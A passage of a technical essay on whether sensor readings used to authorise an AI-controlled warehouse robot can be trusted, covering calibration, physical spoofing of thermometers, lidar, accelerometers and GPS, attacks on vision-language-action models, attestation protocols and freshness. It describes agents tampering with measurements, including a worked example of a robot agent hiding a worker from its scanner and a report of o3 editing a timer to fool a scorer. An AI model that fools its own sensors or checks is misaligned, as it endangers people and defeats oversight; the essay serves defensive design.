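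The meaning of a sensor's output depends on how the sensor is configured. Suppose the robot uses its accelerometer to measure how hard it brakes. The sensor in SensorGuard-RV reports acceleration on a scale of 4,096 steps, which Noori and Shepherd set to cover plus or minus 2 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the software is mistakenly set for a range of plus or minus 8 g, every reading comes out four times too large. A true deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared appears to be 6.4, and the stopping distance in Or's example falls from 0.95 to 0.61 metres. With a reliable clearance of 0.8 metres, the policy would then let the robot move. SensorGuard-RV's packets don't include the range, so the receiving program must already have it.

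Calibration matters because a sensor can drift while its key and settings stay the same. If the scanner reads 20 centimetres too far, a worker at 0.8 metres appears to be at 1.0 metre, beyond the stopping distance. A calibration laboratory could sign a certificate that gives the scanner's maximum error and an expiry date. The policy would subtract that error from each reading and reject readings taken after the certificate expired.

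The sensor's mounting position is harder to establish because the sensor usually can't detect it. If the scanner sits 30 centimetres behind the front bumper, a reading of 1.1 metres means a clearance of only 0.8 metres. If someone takes the scanner off the robot and leaves it on a shelf, it will keep signing accurate distances from the shelf. The same problem arises in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025), where sensors recognise people and help decide whether to open a door. Each sensor attests its hardware and software, then publishes its type and location in a directory. The attestation doesn't show that the published location is correct, so someone has to check where the sensor is.

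In the warehouse, a technician can record the scanner's position when fitting it and sign the record. The operator can then test the mounting and calibration together before each shift by parking the robot with its bumper on a mark one metre from a wall. With the scanner 30 centimetres behind the bumper, the reading should be 1.3 metres.

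## The truth of a sensor reading: deception in the physical world

Suppose a thermometer signs its readings inside the sensor, with a certified key, a fresh nonce and a current calibration certificate. Someone closes a hand around it, and it reports 31 degrees in an 18-degree room. Every check on the origin of the reading succeeds. The thermometer has measured its own temperature correctly, but that is no longer the temperature of the room. Premise 6 is that the value is true of the world, and a signature can't establish this because it protects the reading only after the sensor has converted heat into a number.

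Something similar may have happened at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris in April 2026. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the temperature reading at the airport's weather station rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April, nine days after a similar jump. Each jump set the day's highest temperature, and users of the betting site Polymarket had staked about $1.4 million on the highs for those two days. The French weather service filed a police complaint alleging tampering. Some members of a weather forum suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that the cause was unconfirmed.

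Comparison with other measurements showed that something was wrong with the readings. In The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, the head of a weather-risk company says that the jump appeared "at one single station" and that humidity fell sharply at about the same time. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees without adding moisture cuts its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. The two readings together therefore fit a heat source near the station better than a broken thermometer or a number that someone changed later, and a thermometer that signs its readings would still have signed the 21.9 degrees caused by such a heat source.

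### How a genuine reading can be false

| Cause | Thermometer | Robot's laser scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or drift | An ageing part makes it read two degrees high | Dirt on the window hides a dark object |
| Staged scene | Someone warms the sensor | Someone stands a mirror in the aisle |
| Injected signal | Radio interference changes the voltage in its wires | Another laser sends false echoes |
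| The agent's own action | An agent that runs the heating warms the corner where the sensor hangs | An agent parks the robot where boxes hide a worker |

Sensor faults aren't deliberate, so calibration and a test before each shift catch many of them. In a staged scene, the sensor works as designed but measures something misleading. An injected signal enters the sensor by a route its designers didn't intend, so the reading may not match even what is directly in front of the sensor. An agent can use either method, and it has a motive to do so because it is asking for permission.

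Staging a scene can be very cheap. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors, with no electronics, to hide real objects and create false ones in the scans of a lidar, a laser scanner used on many self-driving cars. The false scans caused Autoware, an open-source driving system, to make hazardous manoeuvres.

Suppose a worker in the warehouse stands 0.8 metres in front of the robot, and someone has left a mirror between them, 0.7 metres from the robot and tilted at 45 degrees. The mirror deflects the scanner's beam sideways onto a shelf 2.3 metres from the mirror. The scanner reports 3.0 metres, the length of the beam's path to the shelf, because it can't detect the change in direction.

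A person can also move the landmarks that a robot relies on. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes AARONS, an attack framework that exploits a robot's assumption that landmarks stay in place. If someone swaps the signs for aisles 7 and 8, a robot that navigates by reading them goes to the wrong aisle, even though its camera captured the signs accurately.

### False motion from sound

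The best-known study of signal injection is from 2017, when Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, used sound to control accelerometers. The common microscopic type of accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration shifts the mass, and the sensor turns the shift into a voltage. Sound also pushes on the mass, most strongly at the frequency where it naturally vibrates. If s(t) is the true acceleration, the sensor measures

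ŝ(t) = s(t) + A cos(2πFt + φ),

where F is the frequency of the sound, φ is its phase, and A depends on how loud it is and how close F is to the natural frequency.

The sensor has a filter meant to remove vibrations this fast before it samples the voltage, but in many models the filter lets some of the vibration through. Suppose the mass vibrates naturally at around 3,280 hertz and the sensor takes 150 samples a second. If an attacker plays a tone at 3,300 hertz, the wave completes exactly 22 cycles between samples. Every sample then measures the wave at the same point in its cycle, so the result looks like a steady acceleration. The attacker can then shape the false signal by varying the tone.

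Other accelerometer models have a weak amplifier, which cuts off one side of the wave more than the other when a loud tone exceeds its range. The wave's average is then above or below zero, and even a good filter passes that offset on as real acceleration.

Trippel and colleagues tested two specimens each of 20 models from five manufacturers. They hung a speaker 10 centimetres above each sensor and played tones from 2 to 30 kilohertz at about 110 decibels. The filter flaw affected 15 models and the amplifier flaw affected 13. The filter flaw let them control digital sensors for only a second or two at a time, but the amplifier flaw let them keep control indefinitely. Both specimens of each model behaved identically, so an attacker can practise on their own sensor of the same model. In demonstrations, a $5 speaker added 3,000 steps an hour to a Fitbit's count, and a music file playing on a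 phone steered a toy car through an app that relied on the phone's accelerometer.

The test conditions limit how far these results apply to the robot. The speaker was 10 centimetres from the sensor, much closer than one across an aisle would be, and the five automotive models were nearly immune, with false readings of at most 0.15 g. The percentages also describe parts sold about a decade ago. On a vulnerable sensor, though, a false 0.5 g added to the reading would make braking at 1.6 metres per second squared look about four times as strong. Noori and Shepherd's design, which encrypts readings in hardware beside the processor, would protect the false value just as it would a true one.

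Software can cancel some of the false signal. If the sensor takes two samples half a vibration cycle apart, the tone pushes one reading up and the other down by the same amount, so their average is close to the true acceleration. Sampling at random moments also prevents the steady offset. Both methods work against the filter flaw but not the amplifier flaw, which needs better hardware.

### False echoes from lasers

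A lidar measures distance by timing its own laser pulses, so pulses from another laser can interfere with it. The first attacks added a few hundred false points to a scan. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the best injection attack could by then corrupt 99% of the points across an 83-degree arc, and the best removal attack could erase almost all points within an 80-degree arc. Either arc covers most of what lies ahead of a robot in an aisle.

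The removal attack fires pulses at a very high rate to disrupt the true echoes, so the lidar doesn't record the object. An improved version fires only while the lidar is scanning the chosen direction. *ATLAS* (2026) models such attacks in a benchmark of more than 460,000 scans from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. Developers can use it to compare detection systems without buying lasers, but its attacks are simulations added to recorded scans.

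Other attacks target a robot's estimate of its own position, which it gets by matching each scan against earlier ones. Older versions often failed in places with many distinctive features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate in cities and indoors by changing the false points over time to suit the matching method. They also built a defence that uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. If successive scans show the robot moving three metres in a second but the inertial sensors indicate 1.2 metres, the scans are suspect. An attacker could try to beat this check by also disturbing the inertial sensors with sound, but the two false movements would have to agree.

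A false scan doesn't always cause an accident. *SoK* (2025) traces attacks on self-driving vehicles from the sensor to the final outcome. An attack that removes an object from the scan leads to a collision only if the vehicle relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors and the attacker can sustain the attack at close range on a moving target. A demonstration that fools a detector for one frame is far from meeting these conditions.

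### Satellite positions in 2025 and 2026

Satellite positioning provides the largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory. Jamming covers the satellites' signals with noise so that the receiver can't calculate a position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that make it calculate a false one. An authorization policy can refuse a request when the position is missing, but may grant it when the position is plausible and wrong. Many published counts combine jamming and spoofing.

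ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites a report that interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, nearby ships appeared on maps as if they were at airports and a nuclear power plant. Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026) reports that the shipping-intelligence company Windward counted over 1,100 affected ships on the first day alone, while Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels up to 3 March. The gap suggests that the companies count differently, so their figures show a trend better than a total. Shukla's *GPS Jamming Explained* (2026) reports that Windward's count had passed 1,650 by 7 March.

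Much GPS interference occurs in war zones, but not all of it. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January when seven ships approaching Long Beach reported interference by radio.

False positions also spread. Ships broadcast their positions to each other to avoid collisions, and those positions come from the same satellite receivers. Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that a spoofed ship therefore sends false data to its neighbours, port authorities and insurers. If the warehouse operator builds a map of the yard from the positions its robots report, it can't use that map as an independent check on any robot.

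A false position is easy to detect when it jumps, as when a ship appears to be at an inland airport, but harder to detect when it changes gradually. An attacker who shifts the robot's apparent position by 5 centimetres a second moves it 30 metres in ten minutes. The robot could compare this with the distance its wheels have turned, but at 1.2 metres per second, a 5% error in the wheel measurement is 6 centimetres a second, enough to hide the shift. Signed navigation messages don't prevent this, because the attacker can change when genuine signals arrive, and the receiver calculates its position from those arrival times.

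### Robot models that act on what they see

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into robot commands with no separate program in between, so a false image can cause a wrong movement. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) surveyed 58 attacks on robots of this general kind and classed 29 as attacks on perception and sensors. It notes that errors can grow, since each wrong movement changes the next camera image.

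Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, tested four such models against eight physical attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones. They first simulated the attacks, then carried them out on a real robot arm, where each model made ten attempts to pick up and place a block under each condition. Without an attack, the four models succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts. Under the camera attacks, they succeeded in 12 of 240, and one model, π0, accounted for 11 of those successes. The arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically.

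Lu and colleagues conclude that the real and simulated results agree well. For π0 they differ widely.

| Camera attack | π0 in simulation, object tasks, strongest setting | π0 on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser aimed at the camera | 78.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 97.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 96.0% | 3 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes from radio interference | 99.0% | 6 of 10 |
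| Picture cut and misjoined by radio interference | 94.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 83.4% | 1 of 10 |

The real task and its training data differed from the simulated ones, and there were only ten attempts. Even so, an operator who had relied on the simulator would have thought π0 almost immune to a projector. The success rate is also a poor measure of danger, because an arm that stops and an arm that hits someone both count as failures.

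In the voice attack, the researchers sent the microphone an inaudible order to ignore the instruction and stay still. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed every attempt, while π0 and a variant called π0-fast each succeeded nine times out of ten. OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that makes it follow instructions more closely, which probably also made it follow the attacker's order.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) used a simpler method, an ordinary spotlight, to defeat a smaller model. Training the model on more varied lighting seemed to fix the problem in simulation, but tests on a real robot showed that the model had learned to ignore colour. A robot running it might handle any lighting but still bring the green box when asked for the red one.

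Retraining has had partial success elsewhere. Lu and colleagues mixed attacked images into the training data, which raised OpenVLA's success on object tasks under medium ultrasound blur from 0% to 66.6%. Against the cut and misjoined picture, success rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%. These tests were simulated and used the same types of attack as the training. *VLAGuard* (2026) studied printed patches that draw a model's attention away from its task. Its retraining method cut OpenVLA's failure rate in simulation from 100% to 25.9%. In 2,000 real trials under severe attack, it raised average success from 23.0% to 67.4%, which is still too low for a robot to work near people.

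Another approach checks the camera against the robot's joint sensors, which report where its real arm is. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) includes an attack that adds the image of a second robot arm to the scene, which cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7% across four sets of tasks. A program can look for an arm in the picture that doesn't match the joint readings. But joint sensors don't detect people or pallets, so this check can't reveal a false picture of an empty aisle.

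Written instructions can mislead an agent even when the camera reading is genuine and true. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), text placed in the scene misled the tested models in over 80% of physical trials. The sign really is there, but premise 3 fails because the agent takes it for an order from its principal.

### When the agent changes the reading

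In all these attacks, someone outside the system deceives the agent, but an agent can also produce the false reading itself. The standard illustration is SmartVault, a thought experiment that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center published in 2021 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many moving parts that people can't follow a plan for running it, so they judge each plan by the camera footage the system predicts. The system searches for plans whose footage shows the diamond in place. Some of these plans stop thieves, but others let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks the same, so both kinds of plan get the same score. More cameras make a successful trick harder to find, but a powerful enough search may find one that defeats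 them all.

To predict the footage, the system probably has to work out what happens to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues ask whether people could train it to report what it has worked out. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer themselves. In those cases, a system that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two systems give different answers only when the deception is too good for people to spot, and no training example covers that case. Christiano and colleagues consider many training methods and find a possible counterexample to each.

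A simpler version of the problem could arise in the warehouse. Suppose the operator trains the robot's agent to deliver as many pallets as possible, and the policy grants a move only if the scanner shows enough clearance. A worker is in the way and will leave in 90 seconds. The agent could wait, or it could spend 10 seconds moving to a spot where a stack of boxes hides the worker from the scanner. If moving takes t seconds, waiting takes w, the chance of detection is d and the penalty for detection is equivalent to L seconds, changing the view pays when

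t + dL < w.

With a penalty of 600 seconds, hiding the worker benefits the agent on average whenever the chance of detection is below about 13%. The agent doesn't need a concept of deception to learn this. If it happens to try the second spot during training and delivers more pallets, training will reinforce the behavior. The incentive exists because permission depends on a reading that the agent can influence, and signing the reading doesn't change that. A fixed ceiling camera that the robot can't move or block would remove this particular opportunity.

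Researchers call the general problem measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four sets of text-based test cases for it, one modelled on the vault. Each case has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all of them are positive, a detector has to distinguish real outcomes from tampered measurements. The best methods beat simple ones on most of the sets but fell short of the maximum possible performance. The cases were fixed examples, and the paper leaves for future work the more direct test of training an agent and seeing whether it tampers.

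Results since then have been mixed. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question, then looked for the right answers in the models' internal activity. Their best method closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those it had learned from. Because the flaw in these models was simple and deliberately trained, a model that learned to tamper by itself might be harder to read.

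Agents have also tampered without any such training. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make programs run faster. In one case o3 interfered with the timer so that the scorer couldn't measure its program's running time. METR found this or other cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger, more varied set. It suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could often see their scoring code. The clock in these tests was software that the agent could edit, whereas a robot would have to alter a scene or a sensor. But an agent that trains in a simulated warehouse can try many arrangements of boxes.

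### How many corrupted sensors redundancy can tolerate

An obvious defence is to use several sensors and trust the majority. Control theorists have worked out exactly when this works. A system's state is what the operator wants to know, such as a robot's position and speed. The system is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over time determine the state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a system k-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any k of its sensors. Without measurement noise, the operator can recover the exact state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

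The factor of two arises because the operator doesn't know which sensors are corrupted. Suppose two states, x and x′, would produce the same readings on all but 2q sensors. The true state is x, and an attacker makes q of those 2q sensors report what they would report if it were x′. The other q still agree with x. Both states are now consistent with the readings if exactly q sensors are corrupted, so the operator can't tell which state is the true one.

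At least one sensor has to remain after 2q are removed, so fewer than half of the sensors can be corrupted. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls this a fundamental limitation, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same condition for a class of nonlinear systems.

If five sensors each measure the clearance ahead of the robot, any one of them is enough to determine it, so the operator can still determine it when four sensors are lost or two are corrupted. If the true clearance is 0.8 metres and two corrupted sensors report 3.0, the other three report 0.8, and only 0.8 is consistent with at most two corrupted sensors. If the attacker makes a third sensor report 3.0, the same reasoning gives 3.0, and the robot drives at the worker.

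Five sensors often tolerate less than this because they measure different things. Suppose three measure the robot's position and two measure only its speed. If the operator loses all three position sensors and one speed sensor, the remaining sensor can't show where the robot is. But after the loss of any two sensors, at least one position sensor remains, and its readings over time also give the speed. The system can therefore tolerate only one corrupted sensor. If an attacker shifts two position sensors by the same amount, they match each other but not the third, and the speed readings are consistent with either position.

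The condition depends only on how many sensors are corrupted, not on how the attacker reached them. If each of five clearance sensors has an independent 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance that three or more are corrupted is about 0.12%. If the five are identical scanners and one laser can blind them all, the chance is 5%, about 43 times as high, and the redundancy adds no protection against this attack. Mixing three scanners of one make with two of another isn't enough, since the three still form a majority. To tolerate any single weakness, the operator needs at least three kinds of sensor, so that no more than two of the five share it.

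Sensors of different kinds can still share a viewpoint, a power supply or a clock. If a laser scanner, a camera and a radar are all mounted on a robot's front bumper, an agent that parks the robot behind boxes hides a worker on the other side from at least the first two. A policy that takes its clearance from the same camera as the agent's model is exposed to the same camera errors.

Noise weakens the guarantee slightly. If correct scanners normally differ by two centimetres, an attacker can shift one scanner's reading by that much undetected. The policy's safety margin can cover errors of this size. Detecting a disagreement also takes fewer correct sensors than resolving it. If each of the five sensors can determine the clearance alone, one correct sensor is enough to reveal a conflict. But if the robot stops at every conflict, one faulty sensor can keep it idle.

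### Challenging the environment

Active sensors such as lidar, radar and sonar send out a signal and measure what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a scheme in which the sensor switches off its transmitter at random moments. Nothing should then come back, so if the receiver still detects a signal, someone else is sending it. The random timing serves the same purpose as a nonce.

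The attacker can escape detection by noticing the silence quickly, without having to predict it. *Sampling Race* points out that the timing is PyCRA's only secret and that the sensor, like the attacker, needs time to respond. Suppose the receiver takes 8 microseconds to settle after the transmitter switches off, and the attacker's equipment detects the silence and stops transmitting within 3. The false signal is gone before the receiver can take a reliable sample. A faster receiver gives the attacker less time to stop, but he can still stop in time if he buys faster equipment.

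PyCRA can't protect a sensor that emits no signal of its own, such as a thermometer, an accelerometer or an ordinary camera. It also fails against the mirror in the aisle, because the mirror reflects the scanner's own light, which stops whenever the scanner stops emitting.

### Judging nearness from shared surroundings

Two devices in the same place usually pick up similar sounds, detect the same wireless networks and measure similar temperatures. Some systems compare these readings to decide whether the devices are together. The warehouse operator could use this to check that a scanner that reports being on the robot is not on a shelf in another building.

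Error rates depend heavily on the place. In *Perils of Zero-Interaction Security in the Internet of Things* (2019), Mikhail Fomichev and colleagues tested five published schemes on over 4,250 hours of audio and a billion sensor readings recorded in cars and offices. Error rates ranged from 0.6% to 52.8%. If the robot makes 200 trips in a shift and runs one check per trip, the lowest rate gives about one wrong answer per shift, while the highest is no better than chance.

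Comparing surroundings may be difficult in a warehouse. Every aisle has much the same temperature, networks and fan noise, so a scanner in aisle 2 could pass for one in aisle 7. An attacker can also make two places more alike, for instance by playing the same loud sound in both. Distance bounding would be more reliable. Neither method would detect the mirror, because the scanner is where it should be.

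## Joining sensor, processor and actuator, and keeping the evidence current

The robot can hit someone even if the scanner is in the right place, there is no mirror in the aisle, and the reading is true. This can happen if the robot's computer replaces the reading before it reaches the motors, or if the worker moves before the robot does. Premise 7 is that everything the operator checked still holds when the robot acts. This depends on how the robot's parts pass evidence to one another and how old that evidence is when it arrives.

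### Four links from scanner to motors

The robot's scanner and motor controller each run their own firmware, which a TPM quote from the main computer doesn't cover. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device. One component, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier along with its own. On the robot, that would be the main computer. An altered main computer could pass on evidence from a healthy scanner in another robot, so each component has to sign the verifier's nonce with its own key. The operator's list already ties each scanner to its robot, and it has to tie each motor controller to its robot too.

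| Link | Signed content | Receiver's check | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner to main computer | The scanner's firmware measurements, and each scan with its time | The key belongs to this robot's scanner, the firmware has approval, and the scan is new | The scanner's mounting, calibration and view are right |
| Main computer to agent runtime | A quote or TEE report that covers the runtime and the agent's configuration | The measurements match the reference values | Nothing has changed in memory since the measurement |
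| Agent runtime to policy server | The request, the server's nonce and the reading behind the request | The mandate allows the action, and the software and reading are acceptable | The request serves the principal |
| Policy server to motor controller | A permission that names the robot, the zone, a top speed, a minimum clearance and an expiry time | The server's signature, the robot's name, the expiry time and the current clearance | The brakes work, and nothing else can drive the motors |

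The permission sets limits, and the motor controller applies them to the latest sensor reading, so the robot can brake without first sending the reading to the server and waiting for a reply. But the reading must remain trustworthy even if someone has altered the main computer, and whether it does depends on how the components share keys.

### How components authenticate one another

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by the industry standards group DMTF, lets two components inside a machine check each other. The component that starts the exchange is the requester, and the other is the responder. In the exchange below, the main computer is the requester and the scanner is the responder.

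1. They agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms.
2. The computer fetches the scanner's certificates and sends a random challenge, which the scanner signs.
3. The computer requests measurements of the scanner's firmware and settings.
4. The two derive session keys, which can encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange afterwards.

Signing the measurements is optional in SPDM, so the operator's policy should require it. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) notes that a requester can ask for measurements without authenticating the responder, though the specification discourages this. The scanner should also authenticate the computer before it accepts a command to change its range or sampling rate. None of this requires certificates, because DMTF allows a manufacturer to load a component's public key directly into its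 partner in a trusted setting, such as the factory.

Session keys are fast, but if the scanner and the main computer share one, either can compute a valid tag for any distance. The computer can still use the tag to confirm that the scanner sent a reading, but the motor controller can't, because an altered computer could have invented both the reading and the tag. The scanner therefore needs a separate session with the motor controller, or it has to sign its readings with a private key.

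Authentication at start-up adds little delay. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, measured it at tens of milliseconds on a simple virtual device. Protecting the data afterwards can add much more. On their virtual hard drive, encryption slowed long sequential reads and writes by several orders of magnitude. A scanner sends far less data than a hard drive, and the motor controller needs only the smallest distance in each scan.

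SPDM is most widely adopted in data centres. Nvidia's documentation for its networking products lists SPDM commands for collecting device measurements, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* made the protocol an international standard in 2026. The MIPI Alliance has built an SPDM-based framework for image sensors in cars, which it also considers suitable for industrial machine vision. The framework's newest part, released in December 2025, protects the commands that a processor sends to a camera, according to MIPI Alliance's *What’s New in MIPI Security*. Only MIPI members can read the framework's specifications. An ordinary warehouse scanner may not support SPDM, so the operator would have to ask the manufacturer.

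### Admitting a device to a confidential virtual machine

If the agent's model runs on a rented server, its confidential virtual machine must also determine which of the server's devices to trust. By default it trusts none, so a network card or GPU writes its data to shared memory, which the hypervisor can read, and the virtual machine copies it from there. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a virtual machine give a particular device access to its protected memory. AMD (2023) describes how this works on its processors.

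1. The host's security processor authenticates the device through SPDM and opens an encrypted session.
2. The two agree on keys that encrypt and authenticate all traffic on the link between host and device.
3. The device locks its configuration, so the hypervisor can't alter it during the inspection.
4. The virtual machine examines the device's certificates, its measurements, and a report of how its registers map into memory.
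5. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the security processor gives the device access to protected memory.

The virtual machine still relies on the device's manufacturer to keep customers' data separate inside the device. TDISP also doesn't check the data that reaches the device from outside, so a network card that passes every inspection can still deliver a false distance reading sent by an altered robot.

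AMD's paper sets out design goals, and its opening notice warns that products may not meet them. Linux support was incomplete in early 2026. The kernel changes proposed in *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025) began with link encryption and left device acceptance for later. In February, Kardashevskiy (2026, *PCI/TSM*) posted AMD's changes for locking and accepting devices. In March, Xu (2026, *PCI/TSM*) aimed Intel's counterpart at Linux 7.1, but it covers only link encryption, according to the announcement on LWN. Kardashevskiy lists device attestation as the last of four stages, so developers had yet to add the code for checking a device's certificates and measurements.

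### What a formal proof of the chain covers

Even if each of these exchanges is sound, the whole chain may still have a gap. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove a property of an entire chain. It models a capability machine, a processor on which a program can reach memory only through unforgeable tokens called capabilities. Each capability states which addresses the program may use and what it may do there. An enclave is a program that the processor isolates and whose identity it can attest.

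One of their examples is a trusted sensor. A reader enclave receives a capability for the sensor's address and has the processor confirm that no other program holds one. It then signs an entry point through which others can request a reading. A transformer enclave attests the reader, calls that entry point and doubles the value. The main program attests the transformer, requests a result and asserts that the result is 42. In the warehouse, the reader would correspond to the scanner's driver, the transformer to the program that finds the smallest distance, and the main program to the policy check.

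Untrusted code starts both enclaves and carries their messages. Rousseau and colleagues prove that the assertion never fails, whatever that code does, and the Rocq proof assistant has checked every step. The proof would have been impossible if a flaw in any of the three trusted programs let a wrong value through. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a test, which covers only the attacks the testers try.

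The proof doesn't cover the scanner, its wires or the aisle. The model has no input or output, so an ordinary memory read stands in for the sensor reading, and it always returns 21 because the reader enclave wrote that value there at the start. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a result ever arrives, since the untrusted code can prevent the enclaves from running. The robot's motors must therefore stop when readings stop. The proof covers attestation between programs on one machine, but the robot and the policy server are separate machines connected by a network.

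Rousseau and colleagues also examine two enclaves that attest each other. If each enclave's program contains the other's hash, nobody can compute either hash first. They model a solution by Guoxing Chen and Yinqian Zhang that hashes each program without its list of partners. Both programs then carry the same list of these partial hashes, and each computes the other's full identity from the other's partial hash and a hash of the list. The same problem would arise if the scanner's firmware and the main computer's software each contained the other's reference value. The operator can avoid it by keeping the reference values in a separate signed file.

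### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this weakness the gap between time of check and time of use. At 1.2 metres per second, a robot that acts on a reading 500 milliseconds old has already travelled 0.6 metres since the reading was taken. If the reading put a worker 1.2 metres away, that was more than the 0.95-metre stopping distance. But if the worker has stood still, only 0.6 metres remain, and the robot needs 0.65 metres (0.45 to brake and 0.2 as a margin). If the worker has been walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the two have already collided.

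The oldest acceptable reading depends on the distance. Let R be the reading minus its possible error, v the robot's speed, a its braking deceleration, m the safety margin and u the speed of an approaching person. The person keeps walking while the robot brakes, which takes v/a seconds. The reading's age when braking begins can therefore be at most

A = (R − m − v²/(2a) − uv/a)/(v + u).

With the figures above and a reading of 3.0 metres, A is 0.5 seconds. At 2.0 metres, A falls to about 0.12 seconds. Below 1.7 metres, no reading is recent enough, so the robot should already have slowed down.

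### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

The motor controller needs the age of a reading to apply this limit. RFC 9334 describes three ways for a receiver to assess the age of evidence.

| Method | Requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Sender and receiver have synchronised clocks | A wrong clock makes old evidence look new |
| Nonce | The receiver sends a new random value for every check | Every check takes a round trip |
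| Epoch identifier | A server regularly broadcasts a new value, which senders include | An attacker can hold back the broadcast |

A timestamp needs only one message, and it helps investigators who read the record later. But if the scanner's clock runs 400 milliseconds ahead of the motor controller's, a reading that is 500 milliseconds old appears only 100 milliseconds old. The controller would then allow for 12 centimetres of travel instead of 60.

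With a nonce, the controller can limit the age of a reading using only its own timer. If the scanner measures after receiving the nonce, the reading can't be older than the time since the controller sent it. This works well between two parts of one robot but creates a lot of traffic for a whole fleet, since a server that checks 50 robots ten times a second has to send and track 500 nonces a second.

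An epoch identifier replaces those 500 values with one that all robots share. Suppose the server broadcasts a new identifier every 100 milliseconds, and receivers accept both the current and the previous one because messages take time to arrive. A reading can then be up to 200 milliseconds old, plus any delay in the broadcast. A robot travels 24 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. If an attacker blocks the broadcast to the motor controller, the controller will keep treating the last identifier it received as current. It should therefore discard an identifier after a fixed time, even if no new one has arrived.

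### Repeated attestation and short permissions

The scanner can send new readings many times a second, but the main computer can't produce TPM quotes that often. In the 300 milliseconds that Sakurai gives for a fast quote, the robot travels 36 centimetres. The operator can check the software less often and issue permissions that expire quickly.

If the server checks the software every T seconds and each permission lasts L seconds, software altered just after a check can hold a valid permission for up to T + L seconds. With a check every minute and permissions of 0.3 seconds, this maximum is about a minute, and shortening the permissions further would barely reduce it. The checks must examine the programs in memory as well as the boot registers.

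Short permissions are much more useful when the operator wants to stop the robot. The server withholds the next permission, and a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second stops within 0.81 metres. It travels up to 0.36 metres before the permission expires and 0.45 metres while braking. If the permission lasted five minutes, as Drake suggests for access tokens, the robot could drive 360 metres before it expired.

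For the warehouse robot, a workable schedule might look like this.

| Evidence | Who checks it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reading | Motor controller | At every reading |
| Permission | Motor controller | Several times a second |
| Programs in memory | Policy server | Before each task and every minute |
| Identities and firmware of the components | Main computer and policy server | At every restart or reconnection |
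| Scanner's mounting and calibration | Technician | Every shift and after every repair |
| Reference values and revoked keys | Operator | At every update or security notice |

### Attesting many devices at the same moment

Repeated checks still leave gaps between them. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of gap. On a single device, malware can arrive after one check, run, and restore the original program before the next. In a network, malware can infect device A just after A has passed, when device B has not yet been checked. The verifier then treats both as healthy, although A is now infected.

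The TRAIN design deals with the gap on a single device through small additions to its processor. In one version, the hardware records when program memory last changed. Software can't alter that record, so malware that restores the original program can't restore the old time. In the other version, the hardware blocks every change to program memory except an authenticated update. Either way, the device doesn't have to hash its whole program for each report. On a microcontroller running at 8 megahertz, hashing 4 kilobytes takes about 450 milliseconds, while TRAIN takes 13 milliseconds to check a request and about 30 to produce a report.

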